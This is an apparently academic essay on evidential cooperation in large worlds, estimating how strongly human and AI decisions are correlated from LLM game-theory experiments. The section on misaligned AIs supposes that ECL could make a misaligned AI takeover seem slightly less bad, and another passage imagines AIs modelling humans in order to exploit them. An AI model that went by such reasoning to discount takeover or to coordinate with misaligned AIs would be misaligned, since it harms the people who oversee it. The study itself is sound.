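Suppose an agent helps others only if she accepts the general argument and also concludes that the practical case is good. She reaches each conclusion half the time, independently of the other. Another agent copies her verdict on the argument with probability *s*, whatever that agent's values. Another agent copies her practical conclusion with probability *t*, but only if that agent shares her values. The correlation between her decision to help and another agent's is then *s*/3 if their values differ and (*s* + *t* + *st*)/3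 if they share values.

| Link in judging the argument (*s*) | Link in practical conclusions (*t*) | Correlation across values, as a share of correlation within them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |

The cases in the first two rows are good for cooperation across values. In the last two, most of the link comes from practical conclusions that only like-minded agents share, as one would expect if DiGiovanni is right. Fragility matters less than it seems, because if both links in the second row fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, the ratio would still be about one half.

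People with the same values tend to do the same things, but that alone doesn't justify a high *t*. A person who cares mainly about suffering usually knows that she does. She can therefore already predict that like-minded people will work on reducing suffering, and her own decision to do so adds little to that prediction. Her decision is informative about theirs mainly through what she doesn't know until she has finished deliberating, such as whether she will think her cause can spare the resources. If a model treats like-minded agents as much more correlated than others, the additional correlation has to come from these unknowns.

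The averages also include every like-minded agent in the universe, most of whom are strangers with little else in common with her, so a link of 50 or 90 percent in their practical conclusions seems too high. But the link in how strangers judge an abstract argument could be tiny too, so the disagreement is about which link weakens faster as agents become less alike. If accepting ECL is like checking a proof, many kinds of minds could reach the same verdict for the same reasons. If it depends on a long series of debatable judgments, as Buhler thinks, two agents would need to have a great deal in common to do so.

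Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so deciding whether to accept ECL is probably not much like checking a proof. Capable AIs might settle such questions more decisively. But if they did so with arguments no human has thought of, a human's current conclusion would be little evidence of theirs.

### Which values would linked AIs have?

Buhler accepts that ECL is rational in theory but mainly doubts that anyone can use it. He thinks it should change Alice's priorities only if she (1) has enough entangled counterparts with different values, (2) can find out what those values are and how common each is, and (3) knows how to promote the resulting compromise better than she could by following her own values. He concentrates on the second condition.

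If similar origins affect both reasoning and values, it is wrong to assume that the agents entangled with Alice have the same mix of values as all superrational agents. Buhler also rejects the weaker assumption that the entangled agents who don't share her values are representative of other superrational agents who don't. Such agents would still have come to reason as Alice does in one of a few specific ways, and it would be surprising if every set of values were equally likely to arise in those ways.

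Alice could instead try to trace the paths and predict the values at the end of each, but he thinks this would require extremely accurate and resource-intensive simulations. With poor simulations, she would be more likely to end up a "sucker" than to benefit from cooperation.

This is a particular problem for cooperation with AIs. Even if a developer learned what a typical misaligned AI wants, the few AIs whose reasoning is linked to hers might want something different, and she would never find out. Those AIs might be unusual, perhaps because their makers thought as humans do or trained them in a similar way. The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) notes that people engaged in acausal trade usually want to verify whether the other side is cooperating, but people engaged in ECL don't.

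Oesterheld anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging that with our current knowledge of other agents' values, it seems impractical to work out whether superrational cooperation favors, say, mass surveillance or the death penalty. He still thought we know something about those values, and Buhler thinks he makes a good case for this. Finnveden relies on very general guesses about aliens, for example that they probably prefer more space to less and would rather deal with cooperative agents than with ones prone to conflict.

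The objection about narrow paths is much weaker against guesses this broad, because agents with very different goals would probably want the same things. For example, they might support making an AI less spiteful. The objection applies much more strongly to a developer who tries to give her AI the particular goals she thinks distant AIs have.

Buhler answers that there are no obvious easy opportunities of this kind, and that Alice should do what she would have done without ECL until there is solid evidence for changing course. This default is harder to defend when a gift would provide much more than Alice gives up. If the two groups are equally large, refusing to give up 1 to provide 10 means assuming that her correlation with agents who have other values is less than a tenth of her correlation with like-minded agents. If the gift would provide 1,000, she has to assume it is less than a thousandth,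 which is a much bolder assumption that ignorance alone does not support. However, she also needs good reason to believe that the gift would provide 1,000, which is difficult when she is uncertain what linked AIs want.

Buhler acknowledges that his case against representative values relies on intuitions. He also says he probably stated his views more strongly than he held them, and that they may not reflect what he thinks now.

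### Total and relevant influence

A person's total acausal influence on another agent is all the evidence that her choices provide about the other's choices. Her relevant acausal influence is the part she can use to promote her values, and it can be smaller. Two agents might make most decisions in much the same way, but when one acts on acausal reasoning, her choice may be evidence only about the part of the other's decision-making that also involves such reasoning. In that case, she can cooperate through ECL only with agents who take ECL seriously.

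For example, a distant AI might never have considered acausal reasoning and might divide disputed resources by a simple rule of fairness. If a person follows the same rule out of habit, an observer might learn something about the AI from her behavior. But if she then reads about ECL and asks whether she should be fair because her choice is evidence about the AI's, she is deciding in a way that the AI does not, and it will keep following its rule whatever she concludes.

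This raises the worry that accepting the argument for cooperation breaks the correlation between a person's choice and the choices of everyone who hasn't accepted it. She may decide to cooperate because she resembles other agents, but most of them don't reason this way, so doing so makes her different from them.

The worry is correct, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Before she considered the argument, she was acting out of habit and not trying to influence anyone, so she has not lost a link she was using. Rejecting the argument wouldn't restore it either. If she considers ECL and then keeps everything for herself, her choice is just as poor evidence about the AI that follows its rule as cooperating would be. Agents who have not considered the argument can therefore be left out of the calculation for both of her options.

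Her average correlation with a group depends on what share of its members take ECL seriously. Suppose there are a billion agents who share her values and a billion misaligned AIs, and she is equally correlated with everyone who takes ECL seriously and uncorrelated with everyone else. If 10 percent of the like-minded agents and 1 percent of the AIs take it seriously, her average correlation with the AIs is one tenth of her average correlation with the like-minded agents. If 50 percent of the AIs did, it would be five times as high. The second step of the argument, that capable AIs will come across the case for ECL, can therefore matter as much as the third.

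A weaker link with other agents may remain if people with a strong sense of fairness are more willing to accept ECL, since accepting it would then be evidence about fair-minded agents who have never heard of it. This evidence is much less useful to the person deciding than to an observer. She can usually tell that she has a strong sense of fairness before she reaches a verdict on ECL, and once she has taken that into account, her verdict adds little.

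### Close copies and negative correlations

Oesterheld also discusses whether our choices are correlated only with those of close copies, and whether some correlations might be negative. If only close copies were correlated with us, we would have no reason to help agents with different values, because close copies would normally want what we want. But it would be strange for the correlation to vanish as soon as a copy became slightly inexact. Changing one childhood memory in a copy of Alice would probably not make its judgments independent of hers. The value-neutrality argument suggests that changing what the copy cares about would not greatly affect how it judges ECL either.

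If two agents' choices were negatively correlated, one would be less likely to cooperate when the other did. An AI might follow the same reasoning as a person, predict that agents like her will cooperate, and decide to exploit them. If it made this decision more often when she cooperated than when she didn't, her cooperation would be evidence that the AI would not cooperate.

This could matter a great deal because positive and negative correlations offset each other. If half the AIs had a correlation of 1 in 1,000 with her and the other half minus 1 in 1,000, she would have no reason of this kind to help. The same would be true if she had no idea which sign was more likely and expected both to be equally strong.

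However, a positive correlation is more plausible than a negative one, because it requires only that the two agents tend to judge the same argument in the same way. A negative correlation would require an agent that follows the argument much as she does and then tends to reverse the conclusion. An AI that defects because defection is the dominant choice would have zero correlation with her, since it would defect whether or not she cooperated.

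Negative correlations are more likely when an agent's best response to generosity is to take more and its best response to greed is to back down. In the game of chicken, for example, each driver wants to keep going only if the other swerves. Even in such games, the AI would need some way to track the human's decision, such as a good model of how people reason. The chance that an AI might model humans in order to exploit them is a reason to lower the estimate for AIs in particular, because agents who share her values have less to gain from exploiting her.

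### How much weight this gives to misaligned AIs

Finnveden thinks the case for cooperating is stronger with other people than with AIs, partly because of what we can observe. If some human holds a universe-wide value, we know that evolved minds very similar to our own can come to hold it. We can also promote that value just by supporting the people who hold it, avoiding conflict with them and listening to their advice. Neither advantage applies to the values of distant aliens or AIs.

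Finnveden also considers the case weaker for AIs than for aliens. In a footnote, he says that for now he is more inclined to cooperate with evolved civilizations that have not yet built advanced AI than with misaligned AIs, but that on reflection he might come to think both are equally reasonable.

If the human–AI link holds, it uncomfortably implies that humans might have some reason to consider a misaligned AI's takeover of Earth slightly less bad. The AI would at least promote its own values, and many distant AIs that accept ECL might share them. Giving weight to those distant AIs' values would be evidence that they give weight to ours.

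Finnveden thinks this effect is small and unlikely to reduce the usefulness of work on preventing misalignment by more than half. The link may not exist, and even if it does, it would not justify caring as much about AIs' values as about humans'. The argument also applies only to takeovers by AIs that have universe-wide values and accept ECL. ECL may also slightly lower the priority of other extinction risks. Longtermists who work on AI takeover would mostly be choosing between it and those other risks, so the two effects partly cancel out.

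## Shared origin and common training

Agents may reason alike because they have a common origin. Copies of one AI run on the same parameters, models from rival companies learned from much of the same text, and people wrote most of that text. This could link an AI's choices to a person's even if neither has thought about ECL. But a common origin also gives agents similar habits, and if an agent already knows it has a habit, acting on it gives the agent no further evidence about what others will choose. Researchers can easily measure how often two systems agree, but frequent agreement is compatible with any evidential correlation from zero to one.

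### A ranking of links by origin

The table runs from the strongest link to the weakest. A model's weights are its parameters, the numbers that training sets.

| Pair | What the two share | What can separate their choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Same weights, same prompt, no randomness** | Everything that determines the output | Nothing |
| **Same weights, different prompts or random sampling** | How they weigh a given argument | Instructions, context and chance |
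| **Same family, or one distilled from the other** | Much of their training data, or one model's answers | Size and any training that came afterward |
| **Models from different developers** | Much of the public internet and similar designs | Each developer's later training |
| **A model and a human** | Human writing | Bodies, upbringing and the model's later training |
| **A human and a distant AI** | No text and no ancestors | Almost everything except the problem they face |

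Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The student learns to give the teacher's answers to the kinds of prompts its developers used. The two models' answers should therefore be very similar on those kinds of prompts, but may be less similar on a one-shot dilemma if the training prompts included nothing like it.

The ranking describes typical pairs, and there are exceptions. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models from eight families, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 on how similarly the two models represent the same texts internally. Pairs from the same family tended to score higher, but the lowest score, 0.106, was for two Gemma 3 models of different sizes.

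More similar pairs of models also did better in cooperative games. In a word-guessing game, the number of correct guesses rose by about 66 percent from the least to the most similar pairs. This is only weak evidence for the kind of link that superrationality needs, because one model's output could causally influence the other's choices. The guesser received a hint from its partner, and in the other three cooperative games the models were shown each other's choices and reasoning after each of five rounds. Similarity in the models' early layers predicted cooperation best, which Potter and colleagues think may reflect shared word meanings. Two models could share those meanings and still evaluate an argument for cooperating differently.

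### Copies that sample at random

One-shot games without communication are a better test. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a color or a positive number. Some subjects could give any valid answer. Others would earn a reward only if they matched another subject of the same kind (human or AI), and the rest only if they gave a different answer from the other subject. The table shows how often two subjects gave the same answer.

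| | Free choice | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| **Humans** | 14% | 31% | 4% |

When given a free choice, copies of the same model agreed about four times as often as people did. Half of that gap remained when the two models were different, so overlapping data and similar training seem to produce a good deal of agreement even without shared weights.

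Much of this agreement is habit, but some of it comes from reasoning. Models asked to name any positive number chose 1 only 5.8 percent of the time, but this rose to 78.8 percent when they had to match another model. Separate runs converged on 1 by working out that it was the obvious choice. People do this too, though less reliably. However, players who want to match have no conflict of interest, so the result does not show that the models would also converge on cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma.

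These are all measurements of matching behavior. To see how they relate to evidential correlation, suppose that a model's weights and prompt fix a probability *x* that any one run ends in cooperation, and that runs otherwise differ only by chance. A copy that knows *x* gets no evidence about another copy from its own choice. A copy that is unsure of *x* does get evidence, because its choice indicates whether *x* is high or low. If its beliefs about *x* have mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the evidential correlation is

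σ² / (μ(1 − μ)).

| What the copy believes about *x* | Expected agreement | Chance the other cooperates if it does | Chance the other cooperates if it defects | Evidential correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **It is 95%** | 90.5% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| **It is 95% or 5%, equally likely** | 90.5% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| **It could be anything from 0 to 100%** | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0.33 |
| **It is between 40% and 60%** | 51% | 51% | 49% | 0.01 |

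Running the model thousands of times would show the same agreement rate in the first two rows, but at Hofstadter's payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only in the second. In the first row, each copy expects the other to cooperate almost regardless of its own choice, so it does better by defecting.

If developers publish how often a model cooperates with its copies, later copies that learn the rate lose some of their evidential reason to cooperate. If they then defect as a result, the published rate is no longer accurate. A copy could avoid losing this reason by treating the rate as a fact about earlier runs that had not considered the same argument, which would leave it unsure of *x* again.

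Chance also affects the reasoning. A language model samples each word, so two copies can differ in an early sentence and then reason differently from there. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to think thoroughly before a free choice, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 percent. Agreement also fell when they raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and rose when they lowered it.

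Differences in prompts can matter more than chance. Deployed copies of a model usually serve different users and have different information. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, they may weigh the argument for superrational cooperation similarly, but they will reach the same decision only if it depends more on that argument than on their instructions.

### Playing a known copy

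A link between copies leads to cooperation only if the copies take it into account. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing an identical copy. The models' written reasoning changed a good deal, with more mentions of obvious meeting points when they had to match and of randomizing when they had to differ. But agreement rose by only 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by only 2 points when differing was rewarded.

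*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) had 13 models play one-shot games without communication, including some with real conflicts of interest. Each model was told that the other player was running the same model. A score of 0 meant that the pair did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, and 1 meant the best joint result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games, and most of the smaller open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

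These scores show that copies cooperate some of the time, but not that their choices are linked. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two players who each cooperated 38 percent of the time, independently of each other, would score 0.5. Every model was also told that it was playing itself, so the scores can't show how much that information contributed to cooperation.

The failures are more revealing. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, three Gemma models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible score of −1. In the naming experiment, copies of another Gemma model gave the same answer 93 percent of the time even when only different answers earned a reward. These models apparently had a strong common tendency that they could not overcome even when it lowered their reward. One would expect this of agents that run the same procedure, but an observer who already knew the tendency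 would again learn nothing about one copy's choice from the other's.

Some evidence suggests that correlation affects models' cooperation more than identity does. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analyzed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Most models also cooperate more when told that the other player's reasoning is similar to theirs.

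In other experiments, naming the other player affected models' choices in ways that correlation can't easily explain. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) had pairs of models decide in each of 20 rounds how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot. Some models were told, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both models were instructed to prioritize collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told this. When both were instructed to maximize their own payoff, it contributed 3 points more. With reworded prompts and no request for reasoning, these differences shrank to −0.5 and 0.1. Learning that it faced a copy would give a superrational player a reason to contribute more, but no reason to contribute less.

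Labels can even hurt cooperation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had groups of nine to 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families, work on shared tasks. When agents could see each other's model family, they split into clusters by label and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. The agents interacted over many rounds, so they were responding to what they knew and observed. A model's response to "you are playing a copy" is likewise not necessarily superrationality.

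*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how such reasoning could arise without anyone teaching it. Classical game theory treats a player's decision as separate from the world the player is predicting. A language model predicts its own next actions along with everything else, and is uncertain about its own decision-making algorithm. If it infers that its partner behaves similarly, then a decision to cooperate is evidence, while it is planning, that the partner will cooperate too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) used the same idea to justify cooperation with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues (2026) also found that AI agents that planned optimally in simple social dilemmas settled into stable cooperation.

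This is evidential correlation in the strict sense, and it depends on the uncertainty about *x* in the earlier table. The experiments are harder to classify. Kundu and Tewolde's group at the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship and Carnegie Mellon reports that agents inferred similarity from their history of interaction, so they could also have been responding to what their partners had done.

### Mistakes in common

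Two systems that are both good at a task will often agree because they are both right, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence that they think alike. Shared errors also make the link between their choices much stronger. Two agents who each judge an argument correctly 70 percent of the time have an evidential correlation of only 0.16 if their errors are independent. If one is wrong in two thirds of the cases where the other is wrong, the correlation rises to 0.60, which is enough for cooperation in Hofstadter's game.

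*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two large collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points in the larger collection and 2.2 points in the smaller one. Two Llama models, one of which Meta had built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. A model can evidently keep nearly all of its predecessor's mistakes through further training.

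More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend continues, future AIs from different companies could make very similar choices, whether or not those choices resemble ours.

Some figures of this kind exaggerate the link. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, and the suggested causes include overlapping training data and similar training from human feedback. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. If two forecasters guessed independently at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points,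 on questions that came out "yes" half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. The models surely did better than guessing, but the correlation alone isn't enough to tell how much of their thinking they share.

Models that make the same mistakes on test questions will also not necessarily make the same choices in dilemmas. Two models may make the same mistakes in chemistry because they were trained on the same inaccurate web pages. That would link their judgments about superrationality only if they also learned the same habits of evaluating arguments or the same confusions about decision theory.

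### What later training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then adjust it, usually with examples of good answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. Models from different companies have most in common with each other and with humans at the first stage. The later stages could preserve, weaken or replace what the models learned in the first.

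The largest comparison suggests that models are more alike in strategic skill than in their willingness to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Rates also changed quickly within a single developer's models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash.

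Most of these games had several rounds, so the rates partly reflect how models responded to earlier moves. In the last round, which is closest to Hofstadter's one-shot game, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and never in the last. The two models behaved similarly early on but for quite different reasons, so someone who relied on that similarity to predict the last round would have been wrong.

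Two AIs that cooperate at different average rates can still be evidentially correlated, but the difference limits how strong the correlation can be. If we treat the two extreme rates as probabilities in a one-shot game, then even if GPT-5 Nano cooperated only when Claude Opus 4.6 did, its chance of cooperating would be 2.1 percent when Claude cooperated and zero when Claude defected. Claude's chance of cooperating would be 100 percent when GPT cooperated and 71 percent when GPT defected. The evidential correlation is therefore at most 0.02 for Claude and 0.29 for GPT. If training makes an AI defect almost every time, its partners have almost no evidential reason to cooperate with it, however similar its reasoning was to theirs before that training.

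Learning to reason at length may push models toward defection. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o in the prisoner's dilemma and two related games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot dilemma, telling each to maximize its own points. Eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, mixed its choices.

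Those eight models came from seven companies and matched almost perfectly. But if each defects because defection is the dominant choice, the match gives them no reason to cooperate. Later training can therefore make models behave more alike while removing the kind of link that could support cooperation. It may also increase similarity in a way that is more useful for cooperation. *Great Models Think Alike* found that shared errors increased with capability more strongly in models that had undergone instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests.

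Models' answers to questions about decision theory are another kind of evidence. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions on Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test whether a model can apply a decision theory, and others test which theory it favors. They found that more capable models tended to favor evidential decision theory (EDT). According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

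This trend should help superrational cooperation among AIs, since an agent that favors EDT is more likely to treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. It is less clear what the trend means for humans. It shows agreement in stated opinions, but most models of the same generation defect in practice unless someone draws their attention to similarity. The trend may also make AIs less like humans, since the philosophers in the survey that Oesterheld cited leaned toward taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If models came to prefer EDT by weighing the arguments, a person who weighs them carefully has some evidence about what an AI will conclude. She has much less evidence if models picked up the preference from a small body of writing by people who already favored EDT.

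### People and models

A model that learned from human writing may have learned to choose as people do, or to follow arguments as they do. The evidence on choices mostly suggests that models choose differently from people.

People seem to cooperate more when they don't know what the other player has done. If the same kinds of people faced every case, Shafir and Tversky's (1992) figures imply that at least 18 percent of players cooperated only because they didn't know the other player's choice. EDT would produce this pattern, but so would wishful thinking or not thinking through both possibilities. The result concerns how people reason about their choices, and it could appear whether or not those choices were correlated.

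The eight models that always defected were in the same position as the players who did not know. If models had learned this human tendency, they should have cooperated at least sometimes. The instruction to maximize points may have suppressed it, but an AI at work will often have similar instructions.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5 percent when their partners kept changing, presumably because a stranger they would not meet again had little chance to return a favor. Most models cooperated more than people did in both cases. The largest drop for any model was 5 points, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 percent when partners changed. Because these were repeated games, they can't measure evidential correlation directly.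 But the results suggest that the models did not act on the same reason as people, so even a match in overall cooperation rates would be a coincidence.

The beauty contest tests reasoning more cleanly because players must predict others' choices in a single round, without seeing their moves. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, often two thirds, wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess 33. If everyone saw that, the best guess would be 22, and so on down to 0. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Alekseenko and colleagues had five models play 16 versions of the game from published studies. Where people had guessed 36.73 on average, the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24.

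The gap seems to grow as models get larger. Small Llama models guessed about as high as people or higher, while the largest guessed much closer to zero. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) likewise found that larger models reason more steps ahead, which brings their choices closer to the equilibrium and further from people's. If this continues, the most capable AIs will match typical human choices least, although they may better match those of people who are unusually careful or know some game theory.

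People's and models' choices could still be correlated even though their averages differ. When the rules changed so that the target depended on the highest guess, both people and models guessed higher. Models may use the same reasoning as people but carry it through more steps. Their choices would be linked if a person who found one more step convincing should expect a model to find it convincing too. The experiment didn't test this, because it compared groups rather than how individual people and models responded to the same new argument. The shared response to the rule change doesn't show such a link either, since anyone who knows the rules can already predict it.

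People's beliefs about AIs also affect how much correlation they need to justify cooperating. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) studied these beliefs using the beauty contest and found that people expect LLM opponents to be both rational and cooperative. In Hofstadter's game, a person who expects an AI to cooperate whatever she does needs an evidential correlation of nearly one half.

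Human writing alone probably could not provide this. Affonso cites reviews that put average human cooperation in one-shot dilemmas at about 37 percent. Suppose a person knows this and is sure that the true rate for people in her situation lies between 30 and 45 percent. By the earlier formula, her choice then has an evidential correlation of less than 0.01 with a random other person's choice. Its correlation with the choice of a model that learned from millions of people's writing would normally be even weaker. For that correlation to be stronger, she would need to be relying on something about human reasoning that these averages don't show, such as how people respond to an argument they have just encountered.

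She can also watch the model play, and its past moves will soon predict its next one better than her own choice could. A shared origin is therefore most useful for predicting AIs that nobody can test, such as future systems or those in situations that developers can't reproduce.

### What remains for distant AIs

Distant AIs are the clearest case of systems that nobody here can test, but they were not trained on any human data. That leaves only two sources of similarity. Their makers may have put them under similar selection pressures, for example by training them to predict records of the makers' behavior and then rewarding them for completing tasks. Or they may have converged on the same reasoning because it is correct or useful.

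Experiments on existing models cannot separate the effects of these sources from the effects of shared text. Affonso attributes the models' similar strategic skill to logical and formal material in their training data, and such material might exist in any technological civilization. But all 25 models learned from human writing, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would agree without it. The growing overlap in errors among capable models has the same limitation. A better test would compare models whose training data had no common source, but this would be difficult because most text is already connected.

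Similar pressures may also produce AIs that have similar abilities but cooperate at different rates. The models in Affonso's experiment had far more in common than two AIs from different galaxies would, yet their cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48. Distant AIs probably vary at least as much in their inclination to cooperate. Those that almost always defect would add almost nothing to a person's average correlation with AIs.

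Shared mistakes would mostly disappear too. Two people from similar cultures may find the same bad argument convincing, but a distant AI has no reason to make human errors. The correlation between its choices and ours would then resemble that between two strangers who look for the right answer independently. Suppose that everyone judges the argument for ECL correctly 70 percent of the time, and that distant agents who share a person's values also share her mistakes often enough for their choices to have a correlation of 0.60 with hers. Her correlation with the AIs would be 0.16, or about 27 percent as much. With equally many agents on each side, she should help the AIs only if her help is worth at least 3.75 times as much to them as what she gives up is worth to her. If everyone judged correctly 95 percent of the time, her correlation with the AIs would be 0.81. Help worth a quarter more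 than what she gives up would then be enough, even if her correlation with like-minded agents were perfect.

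## Estimating similarity without communication

Most of the correlations used so far are assumptions. An agent deciding whether to help distant AIs has to estimate the actual correlations without contacting those AIs, and it will never find out how accurate its estimate was. It can examine its own reasoning, study similar agents that it can observe, model how minds arise, or inspect and simulate another mind's decision procedure. An advanced AI could do far more of each than a person can, but its estimates would be prone to many of the same errors.

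### Sources of evidence

A person can work through the argument for ECL and ask how much her verdict depends on things a distant AI would lack, such as her mood or upbringing, but she can't rerun her mind to check. An AI that can copy itself could make 1,000 pairs of altered copies, giving both members of a pair the same new habits of reasoning but different values. If half the copies accepted ECL, copies matched at random would agree 50 percent of the time, so agreement of 60 percent within pairs would suggest a cross-values correlation of about 0.2. But this estimate would cover only minds the AI can make by altering itself, and distant AIs may be nothing like them. The AI would also have to avoid running a copy so close to itself that it revealed its own verdict, because reaching a verdict it had foreseen would give it no new evidence.

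Introspection probably leads to overestimates of similarity. Kundu and colleagues had five language models judge how similar they were to one another. Each judge saw another model's answers and explanations but not its own answers. The judges gave high ratings even on very hard exam questions, where the models' answers often differed. The ratings fell when the judges saw the answers without the explanations. A person who imagines how an AI would reason is in a worse position than these judges, because she makes up the explanation herself and will find it familiar.

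Observing other agents partly solves this problem. Researchers could give a person and a model many unfamiliar arguments and count how often their verdicts match, which would test for a link in reasoning more directly than comparing average cooperation rates. But weak correlations take many arguments to detect. If each accepts half the arguments, a correlation of 0.05 raises agreement from 50 to 52.5 percent, and distinguishing that from chance would take about 1,600 arguments. A correlation of 0.001 would take about four million. An AI might be able to run that many tests on simulated people, but even weaker correlations can be enough for ECL.

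Any such sample would also come from one planet, early in its history. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL) suggests that agents may reach very different conclusions about ECL depending on how developed their civilization is. It adds that people with minority values may be biased toward joining whatever the larger community regards highly. If so, agreement about ECL among people with different values might partly reflect social pressure that distant AIs do not face.

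To estimate how similar its choices are to those of agents beyond Earth, an agent needs a theory of which minds exist. A person can reason from evolution and from how companies train AI, but has seen only Earth's version of each. An AI might simulate many evolutionary histories and ways of training AI, then record how many of the resulting minds accept ECL and what they value. If its theory left out a common way for minds to arise, running more simulations would make the AI more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

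Developers can inspect a model on Earth directly by running it on any prompt and examining its weights, though they understand only part of what the weights do. Nobody can inspect a distant AI, and although an advanced AI could simulate possible distant AIs, it wouldn't know which of them exist.

Even when an agent can read both programs, similar code is a poor guide to correlation. If a program weighs the argument for cooperating, and a copy differs only in a last line that makes it always output "cooperate", the original's choice is no evidence about the copy's. Conversely, calculators of different makes have different internals but give closely correlated answers. To estimate a correlation from code, an agent has to know which differences affect the decision. If it knew that completely, it could often work out the other agent's choice, which would remove the uncertainty that superrational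 cooperation requires.

### Cooperation based on a similarity score

Two agents can avoid much of this guesswork if a source they both trust tells them how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which two players each submit a policy, such as a computer program, to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Before choosing, each policy receives a single number that measures how much the two policies differ, usually with random noise.

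In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player submits a policy consisting of a threshold, and the policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each policy and is uniform between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the distance is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. The table shows what happens if B keeps a threshold of 1 and A chooses a lower one.

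| A's threshold | A cooperates | B cooperates | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| **0.9** | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| **0.75** | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| **0.5** | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| **0** | 0% | 0% | 1 |

A lower threshold makes A's policy defect more, but it also makes the two policies less alike, so B's policy defects more too. At first, B's cooperation falls by one percentage point for every two that A's falls. A gains 1 each time it defects more and loses 3 each time B does, so it does worse overall. A threshold above 1 would also hurt A, because A already always cooperates and the greater distance would make B defect. Neither player can therefore gain by changing only its own policy when both thresholds are 1, which makes this pair a Nash equilibrium.

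When A's policy changes, B's changes by half as much. The earlier rule for additive games requires *c* to exceed *k*/*g*, which is one third here, so a response of one half is enough. If a cooperator gave the other player less than 2 instead of 3, one half would be too weak and the equilibrium would disappear.

This kind of cooperation doesn't require the players to follow EDT. Submitting a different policy changes the number, and the other player's policy responds to that number. So a player who follows CDT and expects the other to submit a threshold of 1 would also submit 1.

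There are other equilibria. Two policies with thresholds of 0 or less always defect, and two with a shared threshold of 0.3 cooperate 30 percent of the time. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff it could guarantee itself. They also show that the best equilibrium in a symmetric additive game gives both players the same payoff if some natural conditions hold, including that the measure treats both players alike and is lowest for copies.

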